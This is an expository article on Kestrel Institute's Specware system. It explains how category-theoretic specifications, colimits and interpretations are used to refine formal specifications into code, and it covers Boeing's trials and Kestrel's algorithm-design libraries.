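# Specware: composing specifications with category theory and refining them into code

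## Specifications, morphisms and colimits: the ideas before 1995

Specware is a software development system from the Kestrel Institute, a nonprofit research centre in Palo Alto, California. Its users write small formal specifications, combine them into larger ones and refine the result step by step into a program, in Lisp or C for example. Work on the system began in the early 1990s. Its designers wanted to build large programs from parts and still have a proof that the finished program meets its specification. A programmer with some training in logic can prove that a short sorting routine is correct, but the specification for an airlift scheduler is too large to take in at once, and proofs about its parts do not automatically give a proof about the whole.

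The rules for assembling specifications come from category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies objects through the structure-preserving maps between them. Kestrel's Smith (2006) wrote in *Composition by Colimit and Formal Software Development* that the system uses "no deep results" of the theory, and that most of the detailed design work happens inside the specifications, in ordinary logic. Readers need only a few definitions to follow it.

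### Specifications, models and morphisms

A specification is a finite list of types, operations and axioms. A type is a named collection of values (the papers of the 1990s say "sort"), an operation is a named function or constant, and an axiom is a sentence about them in formal logic. The axioms need not define the operations completely. Kestrel Development Corporation's *Specware 4.2 Language Manual* (2009) gives the example of a squaring operation for which the user states only that the square of a product is the product of the squares. This is also true of cubing, so the specification leaves open which function is meant, and the choice can wait until it is time to generate code.

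A model of a specification is a choice of values and functions that makes every axiom true. Suppose a specification has a type Even, an operation next that takes an Even to an Even, and the axiom that next x never equals x. The even integers, with "add two" for next, are a model. "Add one" fails because its results are odd, and so outside the type. Squaring fails because zero squared is zero. The two values "on" and "off", with next switching between them, are also a model, because the specification doesn't require the values to be numbers. Most specifications have many models, and refining a specification means narrowing them down, one design decision at a time, until a program remains.

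A morphism translates one specification into the vocabulary of another. It sends each type of the source to a type of the target, and each operation to an operation that takes and returns the matching types. Every axiom of the source must become a theorem of the target. Smith's example starts from the specification of partial orders, which has a type E, an operation le that compares two elements of E, and three axioms: reflexivity (x le x for every x), transitivity (if x le y and y le z, then x le z) and antisymmetry (if x le y and y le x, then x = y). The morphism sends E to the integers and le to ≤. Reflexivity becomes x ≤ x for every integer x, which is provable, as are the translations of the other two axioms.

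Once the translated axioms are proved in the target, all other theorems of the source hold there too, because a proof in the source translates line by line. Anything a developer has proved about partial orders in general then holds for the integers. Each translated axiom is a proof obligation, and matching names and types is not enough to discharge it. In a counterexample from Kestrel Development Corporation, the source has a function f on the natural numbers with the axiom that f(n) always differs from f(n+1), while the target defines f(n) as the remainder of n² on division by 5. In the target, f(2) and f(3) are both 4, so the translation is not a morphism.

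*Specware* (Srinivas and Jüllig, 1994) reads a morphism from A to B as showing how A is a "part of" B. The same morphism turns any model of B into a model of A. For example, the integers become a model of partial orders when everything except ≤ is forgotten. These two readings let Specware use morphisms to compose specifications and, in an extended form called an interpretation, to refine them.

### Joining specifications

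To combine several specifications, the user first draws a diagram, a graph whose nodes are specifications and whose arrows are morphisms. The arrows show which parts the specifications share. The colimit of the diagram is the single specification formed by joining them along those shared parts. When the diagram consists of two specifications and a third that maps into both, the colimit is called a pushout.

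Smith builds partial orders this way, from three smaller specifications.

| Specification | Type | Operation | Axioms |
|---|---|---|---|
| BinRel | E | le | none |
| PreOrder | E | le | reflexivity, transitivity |
| Antisymmetry | E | le | antisymmetry |

BinRel describes a binary relation without requiring it to have any properties. PreOrder is stronger, but weaker than a partial order. For example, comparing people by their age in years gives a preorder but not a partial order, because two different people of the same age are each related to the other. One morphism goes from BinRel to PreOrder and another from BinRel to Antisymmetry. Both send E to E and le to le, and neither has a proof obligation because BinRel has no axioms to translate.

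The computation starts by forming the disjoint union of all the symbols, in which each symbol is tagged with its origin. Here the union has six members, three copies of E and three of le. The system then merges the symbols that the arrows connect. BinRel's E maps to both PreOrder's E and Antisymmetry's E, so all three become one type, even though no arrow runs directly between PreOrder and Antisymmetry. The three copies of le merge in the same way, which leaves two symbols. Finally, the system rewrites every axiom in terms of the merged symbols and copies it into the result. BinRel has no axioms, PreOrder contributes reflexivity and transitivity, and Antisymmetry contributes antisymmetry. The result is the specification of partial orders, with one type, one operation and these three axioms.

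In *Performance Optimization in Ada*, the report on the first Specware prototype, Jüllig and Srinivas (1995) did the merging with union-find, a textbook algorithm for finding the connected pieces of a graph. According to Smith, computing a colimit takes close to linear time. It requires no theorem proving, because each component's axioms, once renamed, are axioms of the result, so the morphisms from the components into the colimit hold by construction.

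Mathematicians define the colimit by its universal property rather than by this recipe. If PreOrder and Antisymmetry each have a morphism into some specification, and the two morphisms agree on the shared part, BinRel, then there is exactly one morphism from the colimit into that specification that is compatible with both. The integers meet this condition if both copies of le map to ≤. They do not if PreOrder's le maps to ≤ and Antisymmetry's le maps to <, even though each translation is valid alone, because BinRel's single comparison would then have two different images. The universal property guarantees that the colimit merges only what the diagram's arrows force together and adds no axiom of its own.

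All the sharing therefore has to be in the diagram, since identical names have no effect. If Smith had left out BinRel and its arrows, the colimit would have had two unrelated types, one with a reflexive and transitive comparison and the other with an antisymmetric one, and no partial order. Kestrel Development Corporation illustrates the choice with cars: joining "red car" and "fast car" produces a "fast, red car" if the concept "car" is shared, and two cars if nothing is shared.

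Partial sharing is also possible, and is often what the user wants. In Kestrel Institute's *Specware Language Manual* (1998), one diagram contains two copies of the binary-relation specification and links only their types. The colimit has one type with two separate relations on it. These are renamed "parent" and "child" on a type of people, and one further axiom makes each the inverse of the other. The same operation also fills in parameters. A specification of finite sets places no conditions on its element type. A pushout that merges this type with the pair type from a specification of pairs yields sets of pairs, and every theorem about sets holds for them without new proof. Kestrel would later store whole algorithm designs as morphisms and apply them by pushout.

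### Consistent parts, inconsistent whole

A colimit preserves every theorem of its parts, even when those theorems contradict each other. For example, suppose two specifications, Rest and Motion, extend a shared specification that has a type State, a constant start and an operation step from states to states. Rest adds the axiom that step start equals start, and Motion adds the axiom that step x never equals x. A stopped clock is a model of Rest, and a clock that ticks back and forth between two states is a model of Motion. In their pushout, step start both equals start and differs from it. No model can satisfy that, so the pushout is inconsistent, although the merging works exactly as it did for partial orders.

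Kestrel Institute's own example is less obvious. It joins finite sets with finite sequences, merging their collections, empty collections and insertion operations, and uses the bits zero and one as elements. In a set, the order of insertion makes no difference. In a sequence, two insertions with the same result must have inserted the same element. Together these axioms imply that zero equals one, which contradicts an axiom in the specification of bits. One element is in fact enough for a contradiction under the manual's axioms. Inserting an element twice into a set has the same effect as inserting it once, so by the sequence axiom, inserting it once has the same effect as not inserting it. But another sequence axiom states that an insertion never yields the empty collection. The manual is therefore wrong that without the bits, or another type with at least two elements, the element type would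 merely shrink to a single value and no contradiction would arise. This mistake occurs in a small example written to demonstrate inconsistency, so a user with forty specifications in a diagram can hardly expect to judge consistency reliably by inspection.

Specware gives such a user limited help. The 1995 prototype stopped with an error message when a colimit would have merged two types of different construction, such as a type of pairs and a type of functions. In 1998 Kestrel Institute offered no general check for logical contradictions, though the system's theorem prover might find one in some cases. According to the 2009 manual, the system "does not attempt to detect inconsistencies", and in general no algorithm could decide whether a specification is consistent. Because everything follows from a contradiction, any proof obligation for a morphism into an inconsistent specification is provable,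 so completing the proofs does not reveal the problem. The remaining safeguard is refinement. To generate code, the developer must refine the specification into one of the system's built-in theories, and if that theory is consistent, so was the specification. If the specification was contradictory, nobody could complete that refinement, but the developer would discover this perhaps long after the faulty colimit was formed.

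### From Clear and CAT to Kestrel

Little of this was new when Kestrel took it up. Rod Burstall and Joseph Goguen had proposed in 1977 to write specifications by combining theories, and Srinivas and Jüllig treated the technique as well known. Burstall and Goguen's language for this was Clear. According to Donald Sannella, they invented Clear because pages of dense axioms are of little use to anybody, whereas a large specification built from small ones can be understood piece by piece, and many of the pieces can be reused.

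In 1980 Goguen and Burstall sketched CAT, a programming system that would carry specifications through to code. Sannella and Tarlecki, in *Horizontal composability revisited*, call the CAT paper the most influential in its field never to be properly published. The CAT paper's central idea was that development has two dimensions. The horizontal dimension is how the specification is built from parts, and the vertical dimension is its successive refinement from requirements to code. Goguen and Burstall conjectured that the two would not interfere, so that refining the parts down to code and then joining them should give the same result as joining them at every level and then refining.

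Smith calls Specware a descendant of Clear and CAT, and it inherited CAT's weak point. Sannella and Tarlecki know of no theory that entirely fulfilled CAT's plan, and they doubt that anyone should want it fulfilled in full generality, because a program need not have the same structure as its specification. For example, they specify sorting by joining the requirement that the output be a rearrangement of the input with the requirement that it be in order. This is a natural way to specify sorting, but nobody writes a sorting program by combining one program that rearranges lists with another that returns ordered lists. A system that builds code by following the specification's structure will work best where the program's structure happens to match, or where the developer has first restructured the specification to suit the program.

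Kestrel came to these ideas through practical work on deriving programs. Cordell Green founded the institute in 1981, according to Kestrel Institute's staff profile *Dr. Cordell Green*, and by the end of the decade its researchers had several separate systems for this work. One of them, KIDS, designed algorithms using general descriptions of methods such as divide-and-conquer. The user had to show that a given problem was an instance of one of these methods. For example, to place k queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another, the user would treat a partly filled board as a set of candidate solutions and the placing of one more queen as a way to split that set. KIDS then supplied a search program already proved correct for every problem of that form. Kestrel later wrote in *KIDS (Kestrel Interactive Development System) Project* that the hard work of algorithm design lay in constructing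 such translations between theories.

DTRE did the corresponding job for data, replacing abstract types with efficient ones. For example, it replaced sets of numbers with strings of bits, so that set intersection became a bitwise "and". Each replacement was again a translation, under which the axioms for the abstract type had to follow from those for the implementing type. Reacto dealt with reactive systems, which are programs that respond continually to outside events, such as air traffic control software. The user drew nested state machines and attached assertions to the states, and a verifier tried to prove that every transition into a state made its assertion true. Assertions it could not prove became run-time checks.

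The US Air Force's Rome Laboratory, in New York state, funded the attempt to unite the three systems under a contract that ran from September 1991 to November 1994. The aim was to build an assistant for producing fast programs in Ada, the language the US military favoured. Within a year Kestrel had an integrated system and had run it on a highly simplified air traffic control problem. But Jüllig and Srinivas report that each component brought its own engineering faults, and that the concepts KIDS, DTRE and Reacto shared in principle were either invisible in the code or rested on slightly different assumptions in each system. Kestrel spent the rest of the contract on the concepts themselves, making specifications, morphisms and diagrams explicit objects in a new language, Slang, and building Specware as a kernel of tools for them. James McDonald, who had worked on deriving refinements automatically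 in KIDS, designed and implemented the first version, according to Kestrel Institute's *James McDonald*.

Kestrel hoped to sell the result. *SPECWARE, An Advanced Software Development Environment*, an undated award abstract from the US government's small-business research programme (SBIR), promises a shrink-wrapped product with manuals, books and training classes. The prototype that Rome Laboratory received was much more modest. Jüllig and Srinivas judged that it had fully recreated DTRE's refinement of data types in a more general form, though without the planned automatic choice among implementations. They had not yet added KIDS's algorithm design, and early attempts to combine it with data refinement had revealed what they called "subtle interactions". They had several possible approaches to handling Reacto's state machines but had not implemented any of them.

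## The first Specware, 1995–1998: refining specifications into code

Srinivas and Jüllig used topological sorting as an example to explain how the prototype refined specifications. Topological sorting means listing items in an order that respects given constraints. If tasks a and b must both come before task c, then a, b, c is a correct answer, and so is b, a, c. The input is a partial order, and the output is a total order on the same elements, meaning a partial order in which any two elements are comparable. The specification joins partial orders and total orders in a colimit, imports the result and adds an operation, TOPSORT, that relates each input to every acceptable output.

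They wrote it in Slang, which has a Lisp-like notation and is based on higher-order logic, where variables can stand for functions and predicates as well as ordinary values. Slang also has subtypes and quotient types, which were uncommon in specification languages. A subtype contains the values of a type that satisfy some predicate, such as the even numbers among the integers. In a quotient type, two values of an existing type are equal whenever a chosen equivalence relation holds between them, just as 1 and 13 are the same hour on a clock face. Most of the refinements below use one or both of these types.

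### Interpretations

For Srinivas and Jüllig, a specification B refines a specification A if there is a way to construct a model of A from any model of B. A morphism from A to B provides such a construction, but it requires B to have a counterpart for every symbol of A, and B usually lacks some of these counterparts.

Srinivas and McDonald (1996), in *The Architecture of Specware, a Formal Software Development System*, give a small example. The source has a type and a comparison, lt. The target is the natural numbers, with only zero and a successor operation, so lt has nothing to map to. The developer has to define a comparison first: nothing is less than zero, and x is less than the successor of y exactly when x is less than y or equal to it. A morphism can then send lt to the new operation, and the source axioms become theorems about natural numbers. (The source bears the name TOTAL-ORDER,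 but as printed it lacks the axiom that any two different elements are comparable. The natural numbers satisfy that axiom too, so the example survives the omission.)

An interpretation from A to B combines these two moves. It consists of a third specification, the mediator A-as-B, and two morphisms into it:

A → A-as-B ← B

The morphism from B must be a definitional extension, meaning that it is one-to-one and that every type or operation the mediator adds is defined in terms of B. Definitions place no new conditions on B, so each model of B extends to exactly one model of the mediator. Keeping only the parts of that model that interpret A's types and operations gives a model of A. If the mediator could add other axioms, a working implementation of B might violate them and so fail to provide an implementation of A.

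The topological-sorting example represents total orders as sequences. The sequence [b, a, c] represents the order in which b comes before a and a before c, but [a, b, a] doesn't represent any order, because a would have to come both before and after b. The mediator therefore defines the subtype of sequences without duplicates, along with the total-order operations on it, and the source morphism maps total orders to that subtype.

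Partial orders need a quotient as well. They can be represented by directed graphs in which an arrow from x to y means that x must come before y. Only acyclic graphs, in which no path of arrows leads back to its start, represent partial orders, and these form a subtype. Different acyclic graphs can represent the same order. For example, if a graph has arrows from a to b and from b to c, adding an arrow from a to c does not change the order. The mediator therefore defines two acyclic graphs as equal when they have the same transitive closure, which is the graph produced by adding an arrow for every path.

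Specware only partly checked that a mediator was a definitional extension. According to Jüllig and Srinivas, the prototype tested that the morphism was one-to-one and examined the form of the definitions. It would reject a harmless extension that contained an extra theorem. Examining the form also cannot establish, in general, that a definition gives exactly one value for every argument, so the developer remained responsible for ensuring that.

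### Refining in several steps

Developers seldom get from requirements to code in a single interpretation, so they have to compose several. Suppose one interpretation goes from A to B and another from B to C. The definitions in the mediator A-as-B use the vocabulary of B, and the mediator B-as-C has a counterpart for everything in that vocabulary. Specware forms the pushout of the two mediators along B, which restates the definitions in terms of those counterparts. The result, A-as-B-as-C, is the mediator of an interpretation from A to C. It is a definitional extension of C because pushouts preserve definitional extensions and composing two definitional extensions gives another.

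Kestrel Institute illustrates this with sets, bags and sequences. A bag is a collection in which repetitions count but order does not. One interpretation represents sets as bags without duplicates, and another represents each bag as a class of sequences that are permutations of one another. When the two are composed, either [x, y] or [y, x] can represent the set {x, y}, while [x, x, y] represents a bag but no set. Srinivas and Jüllig refine partial orders in the same way. They represent the graphs by a set of nodes and a set of edges, and those sets by sequences, so one sequence lists the elements and another lists the ordered pairs.

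### Refining the parts separately

A developer would rather refine partial orders and total orders separately than refine their colimit as a whole. This parallel composition works only if the separate refinements agree on what the parts share.

Srinivas and Jüllig state the condition in the language of sheaf theory, the mathematics of assembling a whole from overlapping pieces. If a function on the interval from 0 to 2 and another on the interval from 1 to 3 have the same values between 1 and 2, exactly one function on the interval from 0 to 3 agrees with both; otherwise, none does. Mathematicians say that functions therefore form a sheaf, and Srinivas and Jüllig observed that refinements do too. Suppose several parts of a specification S together contain everything in it except symbols that S defines from the rest. If each part has an interpretation into the same target specification B,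 and these interpretations agree wherever the parts overlap, then exactly one interpretation from S to B restricts to all of them.

In principle, then, refining the parts compatibly is enough. But Kestrel could not implement the theorem as stated, and Srinivas and Jüllig give three reasons.

Finding the overlap between arbitrary parts requires a pullback, which extracts what two specifications have in common inside a third, but pullbacks of specifications do not always exist. Specware avoids having to find the overlap by working only with parts that the developer has joined using Specware's operations. In a colimit, for example, the shared parts are already specified in the diagram.

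It is also hard to tell whether two interpretations are equal. They may define the same operation by different formulas, and showing that the formulas are equivalent can take a proof. In Specware, the developer instead supplies an interpretation morphism, which shows how the refinement of a shared part fits into the refinement of a larger part. It consists of three ordinary morphisms, one between the sources, one between the mediators and one between the targets. In the resulting diagram, any two routes with the same start and end must map each symbol to the same symbol, and the system can check this symbol by symbol.

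The theorem also assumes a single target, fixed in advance, but developers usually assemble the target as they go. In Specware the target can therefore be a diagram too, which is built from the targets of the individual interpretations and can be changed later.

Srinivas and Jüllig call the result a diagram refinement. It assigns an interpretation to each node of the source diagram and an interpretation morphism to each arrow. It also maps the shape of the source diagram to the shape of the target diagram. To combine the interpretations, Specware computes one colimit of their sources, one of their mediators and one of their targets. The morphisms between these three colimits form a single interpretation. If the target diagram has a different shape from the source diagram, one more morphism leads from the colimit of the targets to the final target.

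Topological sorting needs such a change of shape. Its target diagram has an extra arrow so that the sequences listing the elements of a partial order and the sequences representing total orders belong to the same type. In Kestrel Institute's example of ordinary sorting, the input is a bag and the output a sequence, and both end up as sequences. The example merges the two copies of the sequence operations that would result from keeping the source diagram's shape. Separate copies are useful only if the developer wants to implement input and output differently.

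Sequential and parallel composition obey a law. Write |Δ| for the interpretation that results from joining the pieces of a diagram refinement Δ. If Δ1 leads from one diagram to a second, and Δ2 from the second to a third, then

|Δ2| ∘ |Δ1| = |Δ2 ∘ Δ1|

On the left, the developer joins the parts after each step and then chains the two joined refinements. On the right, the developer refines each part through both steps and joins them once, at the end. Because the results are the same, one programmer can refine partial orders down to sequences while another works on total orders, or they can combine their work after each step.

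This is a form of the law Goguen and Burstall had conjectured for CAT, though Srinivas and Jüllig considered CAT's version "too constraining to be practically useful". Being able to change the diagram's shape also partly answers Sannella and Tarlecki's objection that a program need not have its specification's structure, but only for data types. The sorting example replaces bags with sequences and stops before choosing a sorting algorithm, the step where the objection applies.

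The law also requires the pieces of each step to agree, and they can fail to agree even in quite simple cases. Kestrel Institute considers bags whose elements are bags. The colimit contains an outer and an inner copy of the bag specification, and merges the outer copy's element type with the inner copy's type of bags. The existing refinement from bags to sequences cannot be applied to both copies at once, because it turns the shared type into a quotient (sequences up to reordering) in the inner copy but leaves it unchanged in the outer copy. The type of sequences would have to be identical to its own quotient, which Specware does not allow. The outer copy would treat [x, y] and [y, x] as different elements even though they represent the same inner bag.

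The manual's solution takes two steps. The first turns the inner bags into sequences and adjusts the outer bags to treat sequences that differ only in order as equal. The second turns the outer bags into sequences. The adjustment works for any equivalence relation, so Kestrel kept it in a library for reuse. Still, a developer has to notice that the obvious parallel refinement is impossible and find the two-step alternative.

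### From Slang to Lisp

Once the specifications are concrete enough, Specware translates them from Slang into a programming language such as Lisp. This step differs from an interpretation because the two languages have different logics. Every Slang operation has a declared type and a value for every argument of that type, whereas Lisp functions have no declared types and may never return a value.

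Srinivas and Jüllig bridge the gap with a framework from the computer scientist José Meseguer. They treat each language as an entailment system, which consists of vocabularies, the sentences that each vocabulary allows, and a relation ⊢, where Γ ⊢ φ means that φ follows from the set of sentences Γ. A translation α from one system to another must preserve entailment:

if Γ ⊢ φ in Slang, then α(Γ) ⊢ α(φ) in Lisp.

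This matches the requirement that refinements within Slang preserve theorems. In Lisp, sentences are function definitions and conditional equations, and deduction rewrites one expression into another, much as a Lisp system does when it evaluates a call.

Their example is the absolute value. In Slang, two axioms define it: if x ≥ 0 then abs x = x, and if x < 0 then abs x = 0 − x. The translation merges them into one function with two branches:

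```
(defun abs (x)
  (cond ((>= x 0) x)
        ((< x 0) (- 0 x))))
```

The Slang axioms imply that the absolute value of −3 is 3, and the corresponding Lisp call evaluates to 3. The translation omits the specification of the integers because Lisp already has integers. Conversely, the empty Slang specification becomes a small Lisp file that defines "implies" and "if and only if", which are built into Slang but not into Lisp. A member of a subtype becomes the same value of the larger type, and a member of a quotient type becomes any one of its representatives. For example, the bag containing 4, 2 and 4 might become the list (2 4 4), and the test for equality of bags becomes a test of whether two lists are permutations of each other.

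This translation handles only part of Slang. Definitions must be constructive, meaning they give a method of computation. Kestrel Institute originally defined two sequences as permutations of each other if they contain every possible element equally often. This definition fails because, with infinitely many possible elements, the test would never finish. The revised definition compares the counts only for elements that occur in either sequence. A definition for the Lisp translator must also apply the function being defined to plain variables. The developer must therefore use "head" and "tail" to rewrite the usual definition of a list's length, which has one equation for the empty list and another for a list with an element added at the front.

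The morphisms in a colimit must be injective, so they may not send two different symbols to the same one. If a component has separate code for operations f and g, and the colimit merges f and g, the merged operation has two programs and no rule for choosing between them. With injective morphisms, Specware can produce the code for a colimit by collecting the code for its components, much as a programming language imports modules. Srinivas and Jüllig make an exception for filling in the parameters of a generic specification.

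Before any of this can start, a developer has to find an algorithm. The definition of PRECEDES, the operation that compares two elements of a total order represented as a sequence, contains an existential quantifier. Such a definition might state that the sequence splits somewhere between x and y without giving a way to find the split. TOPSORT leaves more undecided, because it relates one input to many acceptable outputs and a program must return one. A familiar algorithm repeatedly picks an element that no remaining element has to precede, but interpretations, colimits and sheaves don't lead a developer to it. Srinivas and Jüllig called algorithm synthesis one of the creative parts of software development and described Specware as scaffolding that takes care of the mundane details around it.

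### The working system

According to Srinivas and McDonald, the original version of Specware was an overambitious attempt at algorithm design based on category theory. Its colimit operation worked only for specifications, and its developers had spent too much time on user-friendly syntax and on code for choosing names that users would find intuitive. The system was hard to understand and even harder to extend, so Kestrel started again with a small core. A few months later, the developers realised that they could put a layer of pure category theory underneath the rest, and they wrote it within days because the mathematics was already so well defined and documented. Diagrams of specifications and diagrams of interpretations became instances of one structure and shared one graphical interface, with what Srinivas and McDonald call "a large reduction in code size". They give no figures, but their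 account is specific enough to be good evidence that category theory helped Specware's developers, though not evidence of whether it would help users.

By August 1996 Specware could translate Slang into subsets of Lisp and C++, and into the logic of KITP, a theorem prover for first-order logic. To add another language, a programmer had to supply its syntax, its specifications and morphisms, and a translation from Slang, but could reuse the rest. Users drew and edited diagrams on the screen. Specware could display a diagram refinement as a prism, with the source diagram on the front face and the target diagram on the back.

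The manual for version 2.0.3, from March 1998, shows how one example, sets of nonnegative integers, is refined into Lisp. In four steps, sets become bags, bags become sequences, nonnegative integers become a subtype of the integers, and sequences become Lisp lists. The diagram has three nodes, for sets, numbers and their shared element type. Each step needs one interpretation per node, which makes twelve in total, five of which change nothing. Replacing the numbers affects all three nodes, because a sequence of nonnegative integers must become a sequence of integers with no negative member.

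The manual's earlier refinement from sets to bags was correct but could not be used to produce code. Its test for duplicates was in the mediator, which later refinements did not reach. Kestrel could not make the test constructive there because bags had no operation for removing an element. Moving the test into the bag specification solved this, because later steps could then turn it into a test on lists. The system also rejected some definitions that used an abbreviation, but accepted them once the developer wrote it out in full.

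The generated Lisp follows the axioms literally. Two axioms define insertion into a set: if x is already in the bag, the bag stays as it is, and if x is not in the bag, x is added. The generated function searches the bag for x and, if it doesn't find it, searches again to confirm that x is absent. The manual also states that functions on a subtype check their arguments at run time, which for sets means looking for duplicates on every call. As the manual defines it, this check compares each element with all those after it and can take far longer than the insertion, but the insertion function printed in the manual omits the check. KIDS had tools for simplifying and optimising the programs it derived, and in 1995 Jüllig and Srinivas still listed these among the capabilities to be added to Specware.

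## Boeing trials, design libraries and Metaslang, 1997–2010

Kestrel's examples of refinement were mostly small ones about sets, bags and sequences, but the aircraft maker Boeing tried Specware on engineering software. Michael Healy had started the project there in about 1995. In *Industrial application* (1999), a message to a mailing list for category theorists, he recalled that most of his colleagues at the time thought applying category theory to anything was "a crazy notion".

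Boeing's engineers were writing their knowledge of parts, materials and manufacturing into design programs. If a rule changed, or another department needed it, somebody had to extract it from the code. Williamson and Healy (2000), in *Deriving engineering software from requirements*, argued that code is the wrong thing to reuse, because it comes at the end of a long process and omits most of the reasoning. They wanted to keep the specifications and every refinement step instead. Staff turnover made this more urgent. Williamson (2001), in *Systems Synthesis*, cites US labour statistics showing that mathematical and computer scientists' median time with their employer fell from 5.0 years in 1987 to 3.3 in 2000.

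### Panels and equipment shelves

In 1997 the Boeing team generated the code for one small component of a mechanical design task. Williamson illustrates the method with the layout of holes in an aluminium panel. One specification contains some physics (weight is mass times g, and mass is volume times density). Another contains the volumes of boxes and cylinders, and a third contains the density of the alloy, which is 20 in the example's units. Further specifications add panels and manufacturing costs, which are 5 per unit of volume for raw stock and 2 per unit of volume removed by drilling. The goal is to minimise five times the manufacturing cost plus twice the weight.

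From these figures, each unit of volume drilled out adds 10 to the total and subtracts 40g. When g is above one quarter, drilling more therefore lowers the total, and presumably only the spacing rules keep the optimiser from drilling away most of the panel. This trade-off follows from a physical law, a material property and two prices. No single specification states it, and an engineer can change each of the four inputs separately. To get a program, the team combined the panel specification with a general theory of branch-and-bound, a search method that discards a whole group of layouts once it can show that none of them beats the best found so far.

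The team's manager then told them to scale up, and in 1998 and 1999 they worked on the equipment locator problem, assigning electrical equipment to shelf positions in an airliner. According to March 2001 slides by Kestrel's John Anton, the layout had to comply with federal aviation rules, maintain separations and redundancy, leave the equipment accessible, and keep down such things as cable length. Williamson demonstrated the generated program on 23 February 1999. Healy called it "fairly large" but gave no line count. The team also proved the software correct, often by hand. Later in 1999 they changed several specifications and replayed the derivation to get a new version of the program. Healy reports that they had already used this method to make the code more efficient.

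Williamson estimated that writing the specifications, morphisms and refinements took about twice as long as ordinary development. He expected to recover the time in maintenance, because Specware could reapply the parts of the old derivation that still fitted and flag the rest. But this depends on a theorem prover being able to recheck the proofs. If the team had proved something by hand, they might have to redo that proof whenever the specification changed. Boeing had no estimate of the savings from reuse, which Williamson listed among the questions that still needed study.

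The engineers were interested in the program, and even more in being able to adapt it by editing specifications. But Healy wrote in 1999 that it was "not yet in technology transfer". In *Applying Category Theory to Derive Engineering Software from Encoded Knowledge* (2000), Healy and Williamson judged that they had shown the approach to be feasible, but that it needed more development before most people could use it. In March 2001 Williamson was still proposing work towards "eventual technology transfer". He wanted better tools, a larger library of specifications, and ways to derive user interfaces and build prototypes quickly. He didn't know whether theorem provers would be strong enough, or whether the method would scale to large applications.

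### Where refinements come from

The Boeing team adapted branch-and-bound, a known method, to their panel problem. Williamson, Healy and Barker, in *Reuse of Knowledge at an Appropriate Level of Abstraction* (2000), argued that the thing worth reusing is sometimes a theory of the subject, sometimes a design pattern and sometimes software. Kestrel had a way to store the design patterns.

In established formal methods such as VDM, Z and B, Smith observes, developers mostly invent each refinement by hand and then verify it. Kestrel's hypothesis was that most code follows design ideas that already appear in textbooks, and that a library could store each idea as a morphism A → B. A describes the structure that a problem must have for the idea to apply, and B contains what the idea adds. To use it on a specification Spec0, the developer constructs a morphism from A to Spec0, called a classification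 arrow, which shows that Spec0 has that structure. The pushout then gives the refined specification, Spec1:

```
A  ──→  Spec0
│         │
↓         ↓
B  ──→  Spec1
```

Smith's example for data types stores finite sets of numbers from 1 to 32 as 32-bit vectors, the kind of replacement DTRE had made. The library morphism translates the symbols as follows.

| Finite sets over 1..32 | 32-bit vectors |
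|---|---|
| type of sets | type of bit vectors |
| element, from 1 to 32 | index, from 1 to 32 |
| empty set | vector of zeros |
| add an element | turn on one bit |
| union | bitwise "or" |
| intersection | bitwise "and" |

The set {3, 5} becomes the vector in which only bits 3 and 5 are on. Turning on bits satisfies the set axioms that make the order and repetition of insertions irrelevant. Each vector represents exactly one set, so a plain morphism is enough, without the subtype and quotient that sequences needed.

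An airport scheduler, for example, might use such sets to record which of 32 gates are free. Its specification imports the specification of sets, and this import serves as the classification arrow and needs no proof. The pushout replaces sets with bit vectors throughout the scheduler. The library's author proves the morphism correct once, so later users don't have to. By default, Specware implemented sets as splay trees, a kind of search tree that reorganises itself as the program uses it. The library supplies the code for splay trees, which Smith notes programmers may otherwise avoid because they are harder to write than simpler structures.

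Like any colimit, this pushout can produce a contradiction. This happens, for example, when a library morphism makes an arbitrary relation reflexive and the developer applies it to "less than". McDonald and Anton's *Producing Software Correct by Construction* (2001) describes a class of morphisms that avoid this problem because every model of the source extends to a model of the target. The morphism from an arbitrary element type to sets of that type belongs to this class, since sets can be formed from any collection of values.

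### Algorithms from the library

The same construction works for algorithms. A greedy algorithm builds a solution by repeatedly adding the best component still available. This doesn't always give the best overall result, but it does when the problem is a matroid, a structure that Smith defines by four conditions. In the library, A contains these conditions, and B contains a general greedy program with gaps for the details of a particular problem.

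The minimum spanning tree problem is to find the cheapest set of cables that connects a group of towns. The classification arrow maps "component" to a cable and "acceptable set" to a set of cables without loops. The developer must then prove the matroid conditions. For example, every subset of a loop-free set must be loop-free, and if one loop-free set has more cables than another, the larger set must contain a cable that can be added to the smaller one without closing a loop. Both conditions hold for this problem. The pushout fills the gaps in the program to produce Kruskal's algorithm, which considers the cables from cheapest to most expensive and skips any that would close a loop. If the possible cables are A–B at a cost of 1, B–C at 2, A–C at 3 and C–D at 4, the algorithm takes A–B and B–C, skips A–C and takes C–D, for a total cost of 7.

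Smith adds that a different classification arrow produces Prim's algorithm, which grows a single connected tree from a starting town. He doesn't give the arrow. The obvious choice, defining "acceptable" as "a tree containing the starting town", fails because removing the cable next to that town can leave a set that is no longer acceptable, which violates the condition on subsets.

Finding the arrow is the creative step, and there may be several good ones. *Software Development by Refinement* (Pavlovic and Smith, 2003) gives sorting as an example. Divide-and-conquer algorithms split a problem, solve the pieces and combine the answers. If the developer chooses a simple way to split the input, the system can derive how to combine the sorted pieces, and the result is mergesort. If the developer chooses a simple way to assemble the output, the system can derive how to split the input, and the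 result is quicksort. This also partly answers Sannella and Tarlecki's objection about program structure, because the divide-and-conquer structure comes from the library and the sorting specification doesn't have to contain it.

Designware, a research system built on Specware, arranged such theories in taxonomies, with general methods at the top and faster, more specialised ones further down. The developer started with an easy classification arrow at the top and extended it step by step, while the system worked out the consequences of each choice and used theorem proving to fill in missing parts. Pavlovic and Smith thought it unlikely that this process could be automated in general, because the developer makes design decisions at these steps.

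In the narrow field of scheduling, Kestrel's Planware generated programs automatically from descriptions of tasks and resources. An aircraft in flight, for example, provides transport and requires a crew, while a cargo container only requires transport. Planware matched the services required with those provided, fitted a search algorithm to the result, chose data structures and generated Lisp. From models of cargo, aircraft, crews and ports, it produced 6,560 lines of Metaslang in about a second and then translated them into 19,088 lines of Lisp.

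Kestrel's schedulers were also fast. Anton's slides use 1997 data to compare times for 10,000 item movements: three to eight minutes for Kestrel's airlift scheduler, 2.5 hours for an airlift simulator and 36 hours for another scheduler. McDonald and Anton attribute this speed mainly to Smith's choice of the right class of algorithm. That supports storing algorithm knowledge in a library, but it offers little evidence about category theory.

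### How much the category theory contributed

Smith says that Specware uses "no deep results" of category theory. That fits the examples here, where the pushout is routine and the developer's skill goes into the classification arrow. He also says that the framework was conceptually useful and guided the implementation. Srinivas and McDonald similarly report that a layer of pure category theory shortened Specware's code.

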